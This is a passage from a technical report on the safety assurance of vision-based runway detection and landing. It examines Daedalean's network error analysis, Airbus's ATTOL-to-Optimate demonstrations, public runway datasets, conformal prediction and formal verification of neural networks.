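| Runways absent from training | 16.8 / 292.4 | 1.7° / 6.6° | 17.3 / 312.5 |

The first row is the weakest evidence of how the network performs in new situations, because some of its images were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. On unfamiliar runways, the median angle error is four times as large, and the other two median errors are more than ten times as large. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some features of the training runways and needed further development.

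Errors in the measured angle between the runway's sides can greatly change the calculated height. For an aircraft 100 metres above the ground and lined up with a runway 30 metres wide, the sides form an angle of about 17 degrees in the image. If the network's angle is 0.4 degrees too small, the calculated height is 102 metres. If it is 1.7 degrees too small, the median error on an unfamiliar runway, the height is 111 metres, and an error of 6.6 degrees gives 164 metres. These results are for single images, before the filter combines them.

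The network also underestimated its errors on unfamiliar runways. If its reported uncertainties were right, about 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation, a measure of their expected spread. For the angle between the sides, 78% did on the random images but only 22% did on unfamiliar runways. The filter would therefore give these measurements too much weight when they were least reliable.

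Daedalean's data coverage analysis can't reveal this problem. For the 70% coverage figure, Daedalean counted a range of positions as covered if it contained even one image, and considered only where the aircraft was, not which runway it was approaching.

A test with blurred images was more encouraging. The extractor's errors usually rose much more when Daedalean blurred the runway than when it blurred the background, so the network was mostly using the runway. It also used the horizon, which is reasonable because the horizon shows how the camera is tilted. At Buochs in Switzerland, the network relied more on the surroundings as the aircraft got closer, which could cause trouble at an airport with different surroundings.

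### What the calculated guarantee covers

Balduzzi and colleagues then calculate a generalisation bound for the extractor's error relative to its estimated uncertainty, rather than its error in pixels or metres. They divide each error by the network's uncertainty estimate for that image, so an error of 10 pixels counts as 0.5 if the estimate was 20. A network could meet this kind of bound while making large errors, as long as its uncertainty estimates were also large.

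For the horizontal position of the vanishing point, these ratios averaged 0.284, and the calculation puts the true average between 0.255 and 0.313. It gives similar limits for the other five outputs, and limits for the spread of all six. The chance that any of these limits is wrong is one in 10 million.

These narrow limits depend on the assumed million test images, which Daedalean did not collect. The six validation sets have about 12,000 images in total. With that number, the formula gives limits of about ±0.27, nine times as wide.

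The calculation also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. The measured errors roughly do, except at the extremes. The largest errors are the most dangerous, and they may be more common than a bell curve predicts.

The limits also leave out the runway with biased errors, which would have shifted the glide path vertically in the later simulations.

### Rejecting pictures without a runway

The finished out-of-distribution detector uses the extractor's own uncertainty and rejects a picture if the combined uncertainty is above a threshold. Daedalean tested it on ordinary runway pictures and a set of false detections collected in flight.

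At the chosen threshold, recall was 96.4% and precision 98.6%. This probably means that the system accepted 96.4% of the genuine runway pictures, and that 98.6% of the pictures it accepted really showed a runway. Balduzzi and colleagues describe recall as a measure of missed unfamiliar images, but that doesn't fit their table, where raising the threshold, which lets more pictures through, increases recall and lowers precision. Precision would fall if false detections were more common in service than in the test.

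Rejecting 3.6% of genuine pictures means losing about one every five seconds. The filter can easily bridge these gaps if they are scattered. Most of the rejected pictures showed very distant, very close or barely visible runways.

The test covered only pictures without a runway, so it does not show whether the detector would flag a runway in unfamiliar surroundings or through a dirty lens. The extractor's low uncertainties on unfamiliar runways suggest that it might not, because the detector relies on the same signal.

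### How long an error lasts

Balduzzi and colleagues also measured how long the extractor's errors persist by comparing the error at each moment with the error a short time later. From this they calculated how far apart in time two images must be for their errors to be effectively independent. Averaged over the training approaches, the gap was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds for the five outputs they list. On one approach to Buochs that they had excluded from training, it was 6 seconds for one of the angles.

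An 87-second approach produces 525 images, or about 18 every three seconds. Counting only one independent image per three seconds gives about 29 per approach. The example in the 2020 study needed 34,500 independent images, which would take about 1,200 approaches, compared with 66 if every frame counted as independent.

This estimate is still optimistic because the calculation subtracts each approach's average error before testing for a pattern, so it ignores any error that stays constant throughout the descent.

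### From failed images to failed approaches

These figures can be used to estimate how often a run of bad images could mislead a pilot. Suppose the network fails on 1 in 10,000 images, the guidance goes wrong after five failures in a row, and the aircraft makes one approach per flight hour. On average, one approach in 19 would contain an image on which the network fails.

If the failures are independent, the chance of five in a row is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ per approach, far below any certification limit. If each failure instead lasts for 18 images, about one approach in 340 will contain such a run. That rate would be about 29 times the FAA's limit for a major failure on the lightest aeroplanes, which is one in 10,000 flight hours.

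The second estimate probably overstates the danger, because the filter may reject a sudden jump and a pilot may not react to three seconds of wrong guidance. Rare, large failures may also last longer or shorter than the ordinary errors Daedalean measured. Checking the limit directly would again take about 69,000 trials without a failure, but each trial would now be a whole approach.

Daedalean tried to address this gap by simulation. Its engineers calculated the correct six numbers at each moment of two artificial approaches, one straight and one curved. They added random errors based on the guarantee, converted the results into positions, and ran the filter. They repeated this 20 times for each approach. The unfiltered positions jumped around, especially on the curved approach, while the filtered positions followed the true path without large outliers.

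But the simulation drew an independent error for every image, even though the measured errors lasted about three seconds. Averaging 12 independent errors, two seconds' worth, makes the noise about 3.5 times smaller, but averaging hardly helps if the errors stay nearly the same throughout those two seconds. The simulation therefore shows that the filter removes rapid noise, not that it removes the network's actual errors.

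The filter's design also assumes that errors average out to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues call this assumption valid, but their limits for the average error exclude zero for four of the six outputs. The biases are small compared with the reported uncertainties, but a filter can't average away a constant bias.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are correlated and say that a full analysis should find the causes, include the correlation in the calculation, or use a filter designed for correlated errors. They did none of these in the published work.

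The analysis of the runway tracker has the same weakness, because it assumes that misses are independent. If the detector misses 10% of images and the tracker drops the runway after five misses in a row, the chance of losing the runway during five minutes is 1.6% under that assumption. Raising the limit to ten misses reduces the chance to less than one in a million. But if the same number of misses come in groups of 18, the tracker will lose the runway about ten times in five minutes with either limit.

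Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish random false detections, which rarely line up by chance, from those caused by real objects that look like runways. Their calculation covers only the random ones, but all the false detections during the test flights were caused by real objects, such as a river with two bridges.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a flight simulator to estimate a runway detector's failure rate. The method tests selected distances and descent angles, including some that are dangerous to fly, to find positions where the detector misses the runway. Engineers can use historical flight data to account for how often aircraft occupy each position. This is a better way to search for weak spots than waiting for them to appear in flight. But the images are simulated, and the method only counts missed images, so a developer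 would still have to work out how long the misses last.

### Failure conditions and assurance levels

Balduzzi and colleagues list ten failure conditions for advisory use and eight for autonomous use. They describe the autonomous version only as an example. This table shows the main conditions.

| Failure | Advisory use | Autonomous use |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detection stops working, with or without a warning | Minor | Minor |
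| Guidance stops, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance stops without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| The system's self-monitoring stops working | Major | Catastrophic |

The advisory ratings are low because the pilot can see the runway and land without help. The reasoning behind the rating for wrong guidance is less convincing. Balduzzi and colleagues describe guidance that "seems correct to the crew", then assume that the crew will notice the problem by looking outside. They asked the FAA observers to note any concerns about human factors, but the published results include no experiment on whether pilots notice wrong guidance. In its own worked example, EASA more cautiously assumed that the advisory version could contribute to hazardous failures.

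Based on these classes, Balduzzi and colleagues assign guidance and monitoring level C for advisory use and level A for autonomous use. EASA will not initially accept machine learning at level A, which is also stricter than the level B in Daedalean's own plan.

They assign only level D to runway detection in both uses. This fits poorly with their fault tree for wrong guidance, which lists locking onto the wrong runway, or onto something that is not a runway, as a possible cause. Unless another part of the system reliably catches such mistakes, the detector should need the same level as the guidance that depends on it. The list for autonomous use includes loss of runway detection but not detection of the wrong runway.

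The other published fault tree covers guidance that stops without a warning. It traces the failure to causes such as a broken camera sensor or several missed detections in a row. Both trees cover problems from the test flights and help engineers see which failures to prevent. Neither gives probabilities, so they don't show that the complete system meets the limit for a major failure.

### Fitting the network into DO-178C

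Balduzzi and colleagues go through the ten groups of objectives in DO-178C to connect this work with existing rules. Four groups, including configuration management and quality assurance, need no additional documents for a neural network. For the others, they propose additions such as a data management plan, reviews of the training images, and a record of the exact weights. Where DO-178C calls for checks of source code, they add an analysis of the network's performance. For testing, they add an independent set of images for use on both the training computer and the flight computer.

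They also separate ordinary software requirements from data requirements. One software requirement is that the extractor run in less than 5 milliseconds, which engineers can test in the usual way. A data requirement might be to recognise runways in images within a certain range of brightness, which determines the pictures the team must collect. This division is practical because engineers can keep using DO-178C for everything except the learned part.

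The mapping shows where the new evidence would go, but none of the sample requirements for the extractor sets a minimum accuracy for locating the runway. Without that figure, a regulator could check that Daedalean had measured the 1.7-degree error on unfamiliar runways, but could not judge whether the error was small enough to approve.

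## Airbus's flight demonstrations from 2018 to 2026

Daedalean's prototype displayed guidance on a tablet, and the pilot flew the aircraft. By then, Airbus had already let a camera system steer an airliner in its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL) project, which ran from June 2018 to June 2020. Airbus UpNext, the subsidiary that builds the company's demonstrators, led ATTOL and several later projects. Airbus's announcements about these projects give many flight counts but hardly any measurements, so outsiders can tell roughly what the aircraft did but not how accurately.

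### The first vision-based take-offs

On 18 December 2019, two pilots and three engineers made eight automatic take-offs from Toulouse-Blagnac airport in four and a half hours, according to Airbus (2020). On-board image recognition guided the aircraft instead of the ILS. The pilots lined the aircraft up on the runway, engaged the autopilot while they waited for clearance, and pushed the throttle levers forward. The aircraft then accelerated along the centreline, raised its nose at the speed the crew had entered, and climbed away.

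Taking off is easier for a camera system than landing. The aircraft starts on the runway, so the software does not have to find the runway, and the pilots have already checked that it is the right one. Ordinary instruments measure speed and pitch, so the camera probably had to supply only the aircraft's position relative to the centreline. For a landing, the system also needs the aircraft's height and its distance from the runway. The crew must have landed by other means that day, because Airbus still listed vision-based landing as a next step.

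### More than 500 flights, but thirty landings

Airbus' *ATTOL Project Completion* (2020) reports over 500 test flights. About 450 of them gathered video for developing the algorithms. Six tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings each, so the result is based on thirty landings. Airbus does not explain the remaining flights, more than 40, in the announcement.

Acubed, Airbus's Californian unit, developed the image recognition through its Wayfinder project. Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation* identifies the aircraft as an A350, a long-range twin-engine airliner. Neither account gives the number of cameras, their resolution or the design of the network. Airbus says that ATTOL did not rely on ground equipment such as the ILS, but this does not rule out GPS.

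Airbus also mentions automated tools for labelling images but does not explain how they worked. A common method is to calculate where the runway's corners appear in each frame from the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. This saves a lot of work but needs precise records. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers 7 metres in a tenth of a second, so a camera clock that is wrong by that much matches each image to a position 7 metres from the correct one. An error of 0.1 degrees in the recorded heading shifts the calculated position of a runway 3 kilometres away by about 5 metres. A test set labelled with the same tool would not reveal an error that is the same on every flight.

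### What the landings established

Unlike Daedalean's flights, ATTOL tested a network's estimates as input to the autopilot. An error in an estimate that only moves an outline on a screen has no effect on the next picture. When the estimate drives the autopilot, the aircraft turns towards what the software takes to be the centreline, and the camera takes the next picture from the new position. A constant sideways error would therefore carry the aircraft off to one side while the guidance showed it aligned with the centreline.

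Processing a picture also takes time. If it takes a fifth of a second, the aircraft has moved 14 metres by the time the autopilot responds. If the delay is too long, the autopilot corrects errors that no longer exist, and the aircraft swings from side to side. By landing an A350 under camera guidance, even a few times, Airbus showed that it could connect the parts and keep these effects under control in the conditions it flew in. A simulation can't fully establish this, because engineers may leave out the delay or vibration that causes the problem.

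In the December take-offs, two pilots set the thrust and monitored the aircraft. That division of work is closer to EASA's Level 2 than to Level 3, although Airbus called the result "autonomous".

Assuming one landing per flight, the 450 video flights had a 99% chance of including any given condition that occurs in at least one in 100 landings, but less than a 0.5% chance of including an event that occurs once in 100,000 landings. As a rare case, Acubed cites an elephant on the runway, an example it says came from an African airport.

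Acubed used its own Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-propeller aeroplane, to prepare for collecting more data, and set a target of tens of petabytes. Ten petabytes would hold about 280 million uncompressed 12-megapixel images. Very few would show rare obstacles, such as an elephant on the runway, so developers would have to stage or simulate such cases. Images from the Baron would also differ from those taken by an A350's camera, because the two aircraft fly at different speeds and often use different airports. Acubed would need to show that this difference does not matter before using the Baron's images to support a statistical guarantee for the A350.

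### Thirty landings and the certification targets

Airbus does not say whether all thirty landings succeeded or how often the pilots had to step in. If all thirty succeeded, that would show with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than about 9.5% of landings, because (1 − 0.095)³⁰ is about 5%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 15%.

Even the 9.5% limit assumes that the landings were independent, but landings on the same flight share the light, the weather, and perhaps the runway. If the five landings on each flight always succeeded or failed together, Airbus would have only six independent results, and the limit would be 39%.

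The next table shows how many landings without a failure Airbus would need to demonstrate compliance with the FAA's limits for large aeroplanes, again with 95% confidence. It assumes one landing per flight hour.

| Effect of a failed landing | Limit per flight hour | Landings needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | About 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | About 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | About 3 billion |

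An A350 on long routes lands less often than once an hour. If every flight lasted eight hours, each landing could carry eight times the risk, and the last figure would fall to about 375 million.

Manufacturers of existing automatic landing systems do not fly anywhere near this many landings either. They simulate large numbers of landings with different winds, aircraft weights and signal errors, and check the simulation against far fewer real landings. This works because engineers can describe the errors of an ILS signal fairly well. A camera system would need an equally good description of the network's errors, including how long they last and what causes them. Such a description is easy to get wrong. Daedalean's simulation, for example, treated lasting errors as independent.

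The A350 flights could have supplied data for a better accuracy estimate, but Airbus's announcements include no error figures. Outside engineers can therefore learn more about accuracy from Daedalean's eighteen approaches in a Cessna than from Airbus's thirty landings.

### DragonFly and the emergency landing

UpNext's next project, DragonFly, explored what an airline might use such technology for. Airbus dates the launch to November 2020, while Acubed dates the new demonstrator to 2022. Airbus says it wanted to handle complications including bad weather, late alignment with the runway and airfields without landing aids.

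Airbus (2023) describes tests on an A350-1000 in which the crew simulated a pilot's incapacitation. The aircraft planned a new route that accounted for terrain, weather and flight zones, and communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. The project also covered automatic landing and help with taxiing. In the taxi tests at Toulouse, the system gave audio warnings of obstacles, helped to control speed and showed the crew the way to the runway on an airport map.

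It is unclear how much the landings relied on cameras. Isabelle Lacaze, who led DragonFly, compared the system to a dragonfly recognising landmarks, but Airbus does not specify which sensors guided the landings or how many landings there were. In the same announcement, Airbus said it was starting a project to prepare the next generation of vision algorithms for landing and taxiing, so the existing ones evidently needed more work two and a half years after ATTOL.

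An emergency landing system needs a different safety argument from a pilot's aid. If nobody aboard can fly, nobody can notice and correct a bad approach, but the system is also rarely needed. Suppose an airliner is left without a working pilot once in a million flight hours. The system could then fail on one emergency landing in 1,000 and cause no more than one accident in a billion flight hours. About 3,000 landings without a failure would demonstrate that failure rate, which is expensive but not unreasonable. Airbus would also have to show that the system almost never takes over from a healthy crew.

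A landing system that is good enough as a last resort for a crew of two might be inadequate for a lone pilot, because two pilots seldom become incapacitated on the same flight, while a lone pilot's illness leaves no one to fly the aircraft. Pilots' unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association in North America, oppose single-pilot airliners partly because a second pilot protects against incapacitation. In 2020, Airbus listed pilot shortages among the problems it hoped autonomy could help with, but said in the same release that pilots would "remain at the heart of operations".

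### Shared technology in Auto'Mate

Auto'Mate, a joint project of UpNext and Airbus Defence and Space, applied similar technology to air-to-air refuelling. Airbus' *Pioneering the future of flight* lists the main technologies as accurate relative navigation, communication between the aircraft, and an algorithm that coordinates their movements. The project combined several types of camera with lidar, precise satellite positioning and AI.

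The geometry of refuelling resembles that of landing, since in both cases the software has to work out an aircraft's position relative to an object of known shape. Engineers could reuse the cameras, the processing and perhaps some of the training tools, but not the performance evidence, because a low error rate on pictures of other aircraft does not guarantee a low error rate on pictures of runways. Refuelling also differs from landing at a small airfield because the two aircraft can exchange data, while the runway transmits nothing.

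### Optimate and the move to taxiing

UpNext moved most of the testing to the ground with Optimate, which it presented in May 2024. Airbus' *Meet Optimate an extra pair of eyes and ears for pilots* (2024) describes an electric truck with an A350 cockpit, lidar, radar and other positioning sensors. The truck spared Airbus the cost of running an airliner and could drive among real airport traffic. For the final phase, Airbus (2024) planned a fully automated "gate-to-gate" mission on an A350.

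The software was meant to keep an aircraft on the taxiway and stop it from crossing a runway in front of other traffic. FlightGlobal (2025) reported that the truck's collision-avoidance system simulated the A350's 64.7-metre wingspan. Pierre Bizet, a pilot on the project, told Aerospace America that taxiing software needs positions accurate to the centimetre, while accuracy to within metres is enough to avoid collisions in flight. Jonathan Rigaud, Optimate's head, said that GPS had not been robust enough for locating aircraft on the ground. This supports the case for a second source of position, though UpNext was considering quantum sensors as well as cameras.

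The project progressed more slowly than Airbus had planned. In May 2024, the company expected thousands of hours of truck tests and an automated taxi demonstration on the A350 by the end of the year. In March 2025, FlightGlobal reported ground tests of the A350, with flights due in early 2026. By June 2026, the trials had passed 400 hours, according to *Airbus at Vivatech* (Min, 2026), and Airbus described the gate-to-gate mission as still to come.

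On 8 October 2026, Airbus announced the end of Optimate's test campaign. *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) reports a total of 500 hours on the tarmac. This figure does not show whether the A350 flew its gate-to-gate mission. It is also unclear how well the taxi software performed. When Aerospace America asked about the truck tests at Paris Charles de Gaulle, Airbus declined to share early results or explain how it measured success.

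### The Vision Landing Application

Airbus demonstrated another landing technology, its Vision Landing Application, in June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. It uses AI to analyse onboard camera images of the runway in real time. Eight years after starting ATTOL, Airbus describes the technology as still in research and "far from commercial certification".

Airbus wants the camera to give pilots or the aircraft an additional, independent source of position. A camera that checks other guidance could have a much less demanding reliability target than one that guides the landing alone. Suppose satellite guidance misleads an aircraft without warning once in 10 million landings, and the camera misses one such error in 100. If the two fail independently, an error would go undetected once in a billion landings. About 300 trials without a miss would support the camera's assumed miss rate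 with 95% confidence. Each trial would have to include a deliberate error in the satellite position, because a landing with correct satellite guidance doesn't test whether the camera can catch an error.

A disagreement also doesn't show which source is wrong, so the aircraft would have to abandon the approach or use a third source. The cross-check works only if the camera system finds the runway without satellite data. Airbus says the Auto'Mate technologies, which include satellite positioning, are also used for vision-based landing, so this independence needs to be demonstrated.

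Airbus also has in mind a more ambitious use, landing at remote airstrips with no ground equipment or where satellite signals are unavailable. There would be little to check the camera against, because inertial sensors, which track position by measuring the aircraft's own movements, drift over time and would themselves need correcting from the camera. The requirement would so move back towards the billions of landings in the table.

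Acubed now seems to have a smaller part in this work. Airbus says it has concentrated its main development in a research organisation in Europe. Victoria Coleman, Acubed's head, says in Acubed's *A Decade in Flight* that the unit has merged with Airbus's American research partnerships and advises Airbus on AI. Acubed has not closed, since Airbus's website still listed it in November 2026. Airbus exhibited a modified King Air for autonomous flight work in July 2025, according to Acubed's *Stories & News*. Acubed's recruitment notice *Senior AI Engineer* gives the Wayfinder team's aim as "scalable, certifiable autonomy systems".

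### What Airbus has published about assurance

In its 2026 account, Airbus says its engineers must fully understand how the hardware behaves and be able to see every line of code. Daedalean avoided graphics processors for much the same reason that Airbus sets the hardware requirement. But seeing the code does little to explain a neural network's behaviour, which comes from the weights.

Airbus's announcements about ATTOL and its successors omit the other parts of an assurance argument, such as an operational design domain, a measured error rate on unfamiliar runways, a list of failure conditions or an assurance level. Researchers connected with the company, including Lacasa and colleagues, have published on parts of the problem, and Airbus engineers have co-written work on public runway images. These papers offer methods and data that could support a safety case, but they are not a safety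 case for the software that landed the A350.

More landings alone would not get that software approved. On an airliner, wrong guidance that goes unnoticed during an automatic landing could be catastrophic, so the software would have to meet level A. EASA's initial limits on machine learning exclude that level, so Airbus would have to start by using the camera in a less critical role.

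## Tests by outside researchers on public datasets and with formal verification

Neither Airbus nor Daedalean has released the networks it flew or the images used to train them, so nobody else can repeat their tests. Other researchers have built public collections of runway and aircraft images and tested their own networks on them. Few of these researchers are fully independent of the industry. Airbus employees co-wrote most of the runway studies, and engineers at Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis, co-wrote another. But most of the teams publish their data and code, so others can rerun their experiments.

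### The LARD runway images

Most of this work uses the Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD) dataset. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (*LARD*, 2023) began by defining the operational design domain (ODD) as ranges for the aircraft's position and orientation. Pagetti and colleagues revised the ranges for LARD 2.0.

| Quantity | LARD (2023) | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, 300 metres along the runway | 280 to 6,000 metres from the start of the runway |
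| Angle to either side of the centreline | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
| Descent angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Heading relative to the runway | Up to 10° either way | Up to 24°, narrowing to 18.5° close in |
| Bank | Up to 10° either way | Up to 30°, narrowing to 10° close in |
| Pitch | 8° nose-down to level | 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up |

Both versions also require clear daylight and a runway with painted stripes at its start.

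A program makes each picture by picking a position and orientation within the ranges and sending them to Google Earth Studio, which draws the view from satellite images. Once someone has entered the coordinates of a runway's four corners, the program can calculate where they appear in every picture, so labelling takes almost no work. The first version has 14,433 training images of 32 runways and 2,221 synthetic test images of 79 others. For real test images, the team got permission to use YouTube landing videos and marked the corners by hand. The first release had 103 of these frames, and the collection has since grown to more than 1,800.

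The 2023 ODD allows only one runway that the aircraft could be approaching. This excludes the situation at Vero Beach, where, by one account, Daedalean's prototype could not identify the correct runway among several. It also excludes most airline flying, since 80% of commercial traffic is at airports with two or more runways, according to Pagetti and colleagues. LARD 2.0 covers 260 of the world's busiest airports with about 110,000 images from five sources, three based on satellite maps and two on flight simulators. About half the airports are reserved for testing.

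Pagetti and colleagues also tested a detector just outside its ODD. They trained it to report a runway only if the aircraft was within the ODD's ranges for that runway. The test images also included 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside those ranges, and the detector still reported 57% of them. Because a network can keep detecting runways beyond its ODD, where the statistical guarantee no longer holds, a landing system needs another way to tell when the aircraft has left the ODD.

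### From synthetic to real images

The usual score for a detector is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more runways with fewer false reports. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one closely enough. Researchers measure the overlap by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1. They often average the precision score over ten minimum overlaps, from 0.5 to 0.95. Average precision is not a miss rate, because a low score can mean that the detector misses runways or just that its boxes are a little inaccurate.

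In *YOLO-RWY* (2024), a team led by researchers at Central South University in China trained a detector only on LARD's synthetic images and tested it on both synthetic and real images. They divided the real images into ordinary and difficult cases. The table shows average precision for three combinations of image size, in pixels.

| Training size | Test size | Synthetic | Real, ordinary | Real, difficult |
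|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 640 | 0.760 | 0.611 | 0.413 |
| 640 | 1,280 | 0.785 | 0.744 | 0.517 |
| 1,280 | 1,280 | 0.848 | 0.750 | 0.489 |

In the first row, the score falls by a fifth on ordinary real images and by almost half on difficult ones. The second row uses the same trained network but shrinks the test images less, and most of the gap for ordinary images disappears. Much of the gap between synthetic and real images therefore came from lost detail. Many of the video frames are up to 3,840 pixels wide, so a distant runway almost vanishes when the software reduces them to 640. The gap for difficult images remains large in every row. Training on larger images raised the score on synthetic images most, and lowered the score on difficult images compared with the second row.

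Scores on synthetic images are also a poor guide for choosing between networks. The Chinese team tried adding eight components to a standard detector. Five of them left the synthetic score about the same or slightly better but lowered every score on real images.

### Training for the night

Unlike most academic teams, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had a private set of labelled photographs taken from an aircraft flying approaches to American airports. For *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, they trained one detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports, another on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane, and a third on both. They tested all three on real photographs from eight other airports, 200 taken by day and 200 by night. The training data included no real night images. The scores are average precision on a scale of 0 to 100.

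| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

Adding simulated images improved the daytime score and nearly tripled the nighttime score. The best night score was still well below the worst day score, so the simulated images did not fully replace real night photographs. Small differences in the table mean little, because the test images come from only eight airports and the automatic labels contain errors. The comparison between real and synthetic training is also uneven, because the synthetic set had ten times as many images and covered 199 airports.

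Pagetti and colleagues seem to contradict this result. Their detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on the four other sources. A detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. However, they tested only on computer-generated pictures, which may differ from X-Plane's in ways that real photographs do not. Chigot and colleagues also started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs, and suggest that this helped it handle real runways. Both experiments support mixing sources, but only the one with private images measured how well the mixture works on real runways.

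### Setting a safety margin with conformal prediction

A landing system crops the picture for its second network, so a runway box that is slightly too small may cut off a corner of the runway. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) enlarge each box by a margin based on the detection network's past errors.

Conformal prediction is a general method for setting such margins. The developer runs the finished network on calibration images it did not train on and measures how far each side of the predicted box would have to move outwards to reach the edge of the true box.

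Suppose the developer has 399 calibration images and wants the enlarged box to contain the whole runway at least 90% of the time. The developer divides the permitted 10% of failures equally among the four sides, which allows 2.5% for each. The developer sorts the 399 errors for the left side from smallest to largest and takes the 390th, because 97.5% of 400 is 390. If that error is 12 pixels, the system moves the left side of every future box outwards by 12 pixels. The developer repeats this for the other three sides.

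The guarantee assumes that a new image is no different in kind from the calibration images. Its error is then equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 400, so the chance that it lands in the last ten places, beyond the margin, is at most 10 in 400, or 2.5%, for each side. The chance that at least one of the four sides fails is therefore at most 10%, even if no two ever fail on the same image.

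This argument requires no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed, whereas Daedalean assumed in its calculation that errors follow a bell curve. But like a generalisation bound, the guarantee holds only on average and requires calibration images that match those in service.

Zouzou and colleagues tested two small detectors on LARD images, adding margins to the predicted boxes with the target that 70% of them would contain the whole runway. Between 73.9% and 77.1% of the enlarged boxes did, depending on the detector and the type of margin. The results exceed the target partly because dividing the allowed failures among the four sides is cautious. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, and the boxes grew by an average of 11% to 16% in width and height. Without the margins, hardly any boxes contained the whole runway, although the detectors' average precision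 was about 97 out of 100 on a more lenient scale.

A 70% target is useful for demonstrating the method, but in service it would allow three boxes in ten to cut off part of the runway. A 99.9% target needs at least 3,999 calibration images, and with that minimum, the margin for each side is the largest error in the whole set. A target of one failure in 10 million would need about 40 million images.

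Daedalean's design largely avoids the problem by enlarging the box to three times its size. Even if the factor of three refers to area, the box becomes 73% wider and taller, far more than the published margins require. Enlarging the box lowers the runway's resolution, because the second network receives the crop at a fixed size and the runway fills less of it. Conformal prediction could show how much of the extra space is necessary, but it can't help when the detector misses a runway altogether, because there is no box to enlarge.

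### What formal verification has proved

A normal test checks one picture at a time, while formal verification can prove a statement about infinitely many pictures, such as every version of a photograph in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. In the simplest method, a program replaces each pixel value with an interval and calculates the range of possible results after each layer of the network. If every output in the final range is acceptable, no picture within the limits can cause a failure.

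The calculated ranges become too wide. Suppose a layer outputs two copies of a value between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a program that treats the copies as unrelated gets a range from −2 to 2. These overestimates build up from layer to layer. Better programs keep track of how values depend on each other, which takes more time and memory. If a proof fails, the network may be unsafe or the calculated ranges may be too wide.

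In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to a six-layer runway detector with about 17 million weights, judging by the layer sizes. They used 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, and tried to prove that the intersection over union between the predicted and true boxes stays at 0.5 or more.

| Change to the image | Largest change allowed | Images with a proof |
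|---|---|---|
| Separate noise in every pixel | 0.0004 | 97.2% |
| Separate noise in every pixel | 0.0008 | 27.8% |
| Same brightness change everywhere | 0.004 | 94.4% |
| Same brightness change everywhere | 0.008 | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 38.1% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, these changes are tiny. An ordinary digital photograph has 256 brightness levels per colour, about 0.004 apart. The larger noise limit is a fifth of one level, too small for an ordinary image file to record. The larger brightness limit is two levels, while a cloud passing in front of the sun could change the brightness by dozens of levels.

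The percentages depend on the verification method as well as the network. With the same network and noise, Cohen and colleagues could prove the first case for only 25% of the images when they used a cruder way of calculating the overlap. Their method also revealed a weakness in the detector itself, which was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. A developer could respond by retraining the detector or starting the guidance later.

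A landing system also needs its second network, which locates points on the runway, to withstand the same changes. Cohen and colleagues compared their result with another team's earlier proof for such a network. That network was stable on all its test images only for noise up to 0.00000001, compared with 0.0002 for the box detector, so the two together can tolerate no more noise than the weaker one.

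### Moving the camera

Camera movement is harder to describe mathematically than noise or brightness. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) work out how each pixel changes when the camera shifts or turns. For a flat surface such as a runway, perspective geometry gives an exact formula for this change. The program bounds each pixel's changing value between straight lines and passes these bounds to a verifier.

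Durand and colleagues tried the method on a network that only decides whether a runway is visible. They could certify 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. For the other images, the method could not rule out an error somewhere within the range, though the network may still be right throughout it. An airliner approaching at 140 knots covers 10 centimetres in less than two thousandths of a second, and LARD's ODD allows the heading to vary by 10 degrees or more either way. They had not trained the network to resist such changes, so one trained to do so might do better.

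Larger networks are still hard to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a contest task based on the object detector YOLOv2. The task replaces the main part of the network with a much smaller one and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. Each of the 54 tiles in Daedalean's traffic detector has 97 times as many pixels.

### From one photograph to every runway

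These proofs cover small changes to particular photographs, but a pilot needs the system to find the runway from anywhere in the ODD. The approach region in LARD 2.0 has a volume of about 480 million cubic metres for each runway. If each proof covered a cube 20 centimetres across, it would take about 60 billion proofs to cover the region for one runway, with the aircraft pointing in one direction and in one kind of light.

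Even this would not cover a runway that nobody has photographed. To prove that a network finds every runway in the ODD, engineers would need a complete description of what a runway looks like, which nobody has.

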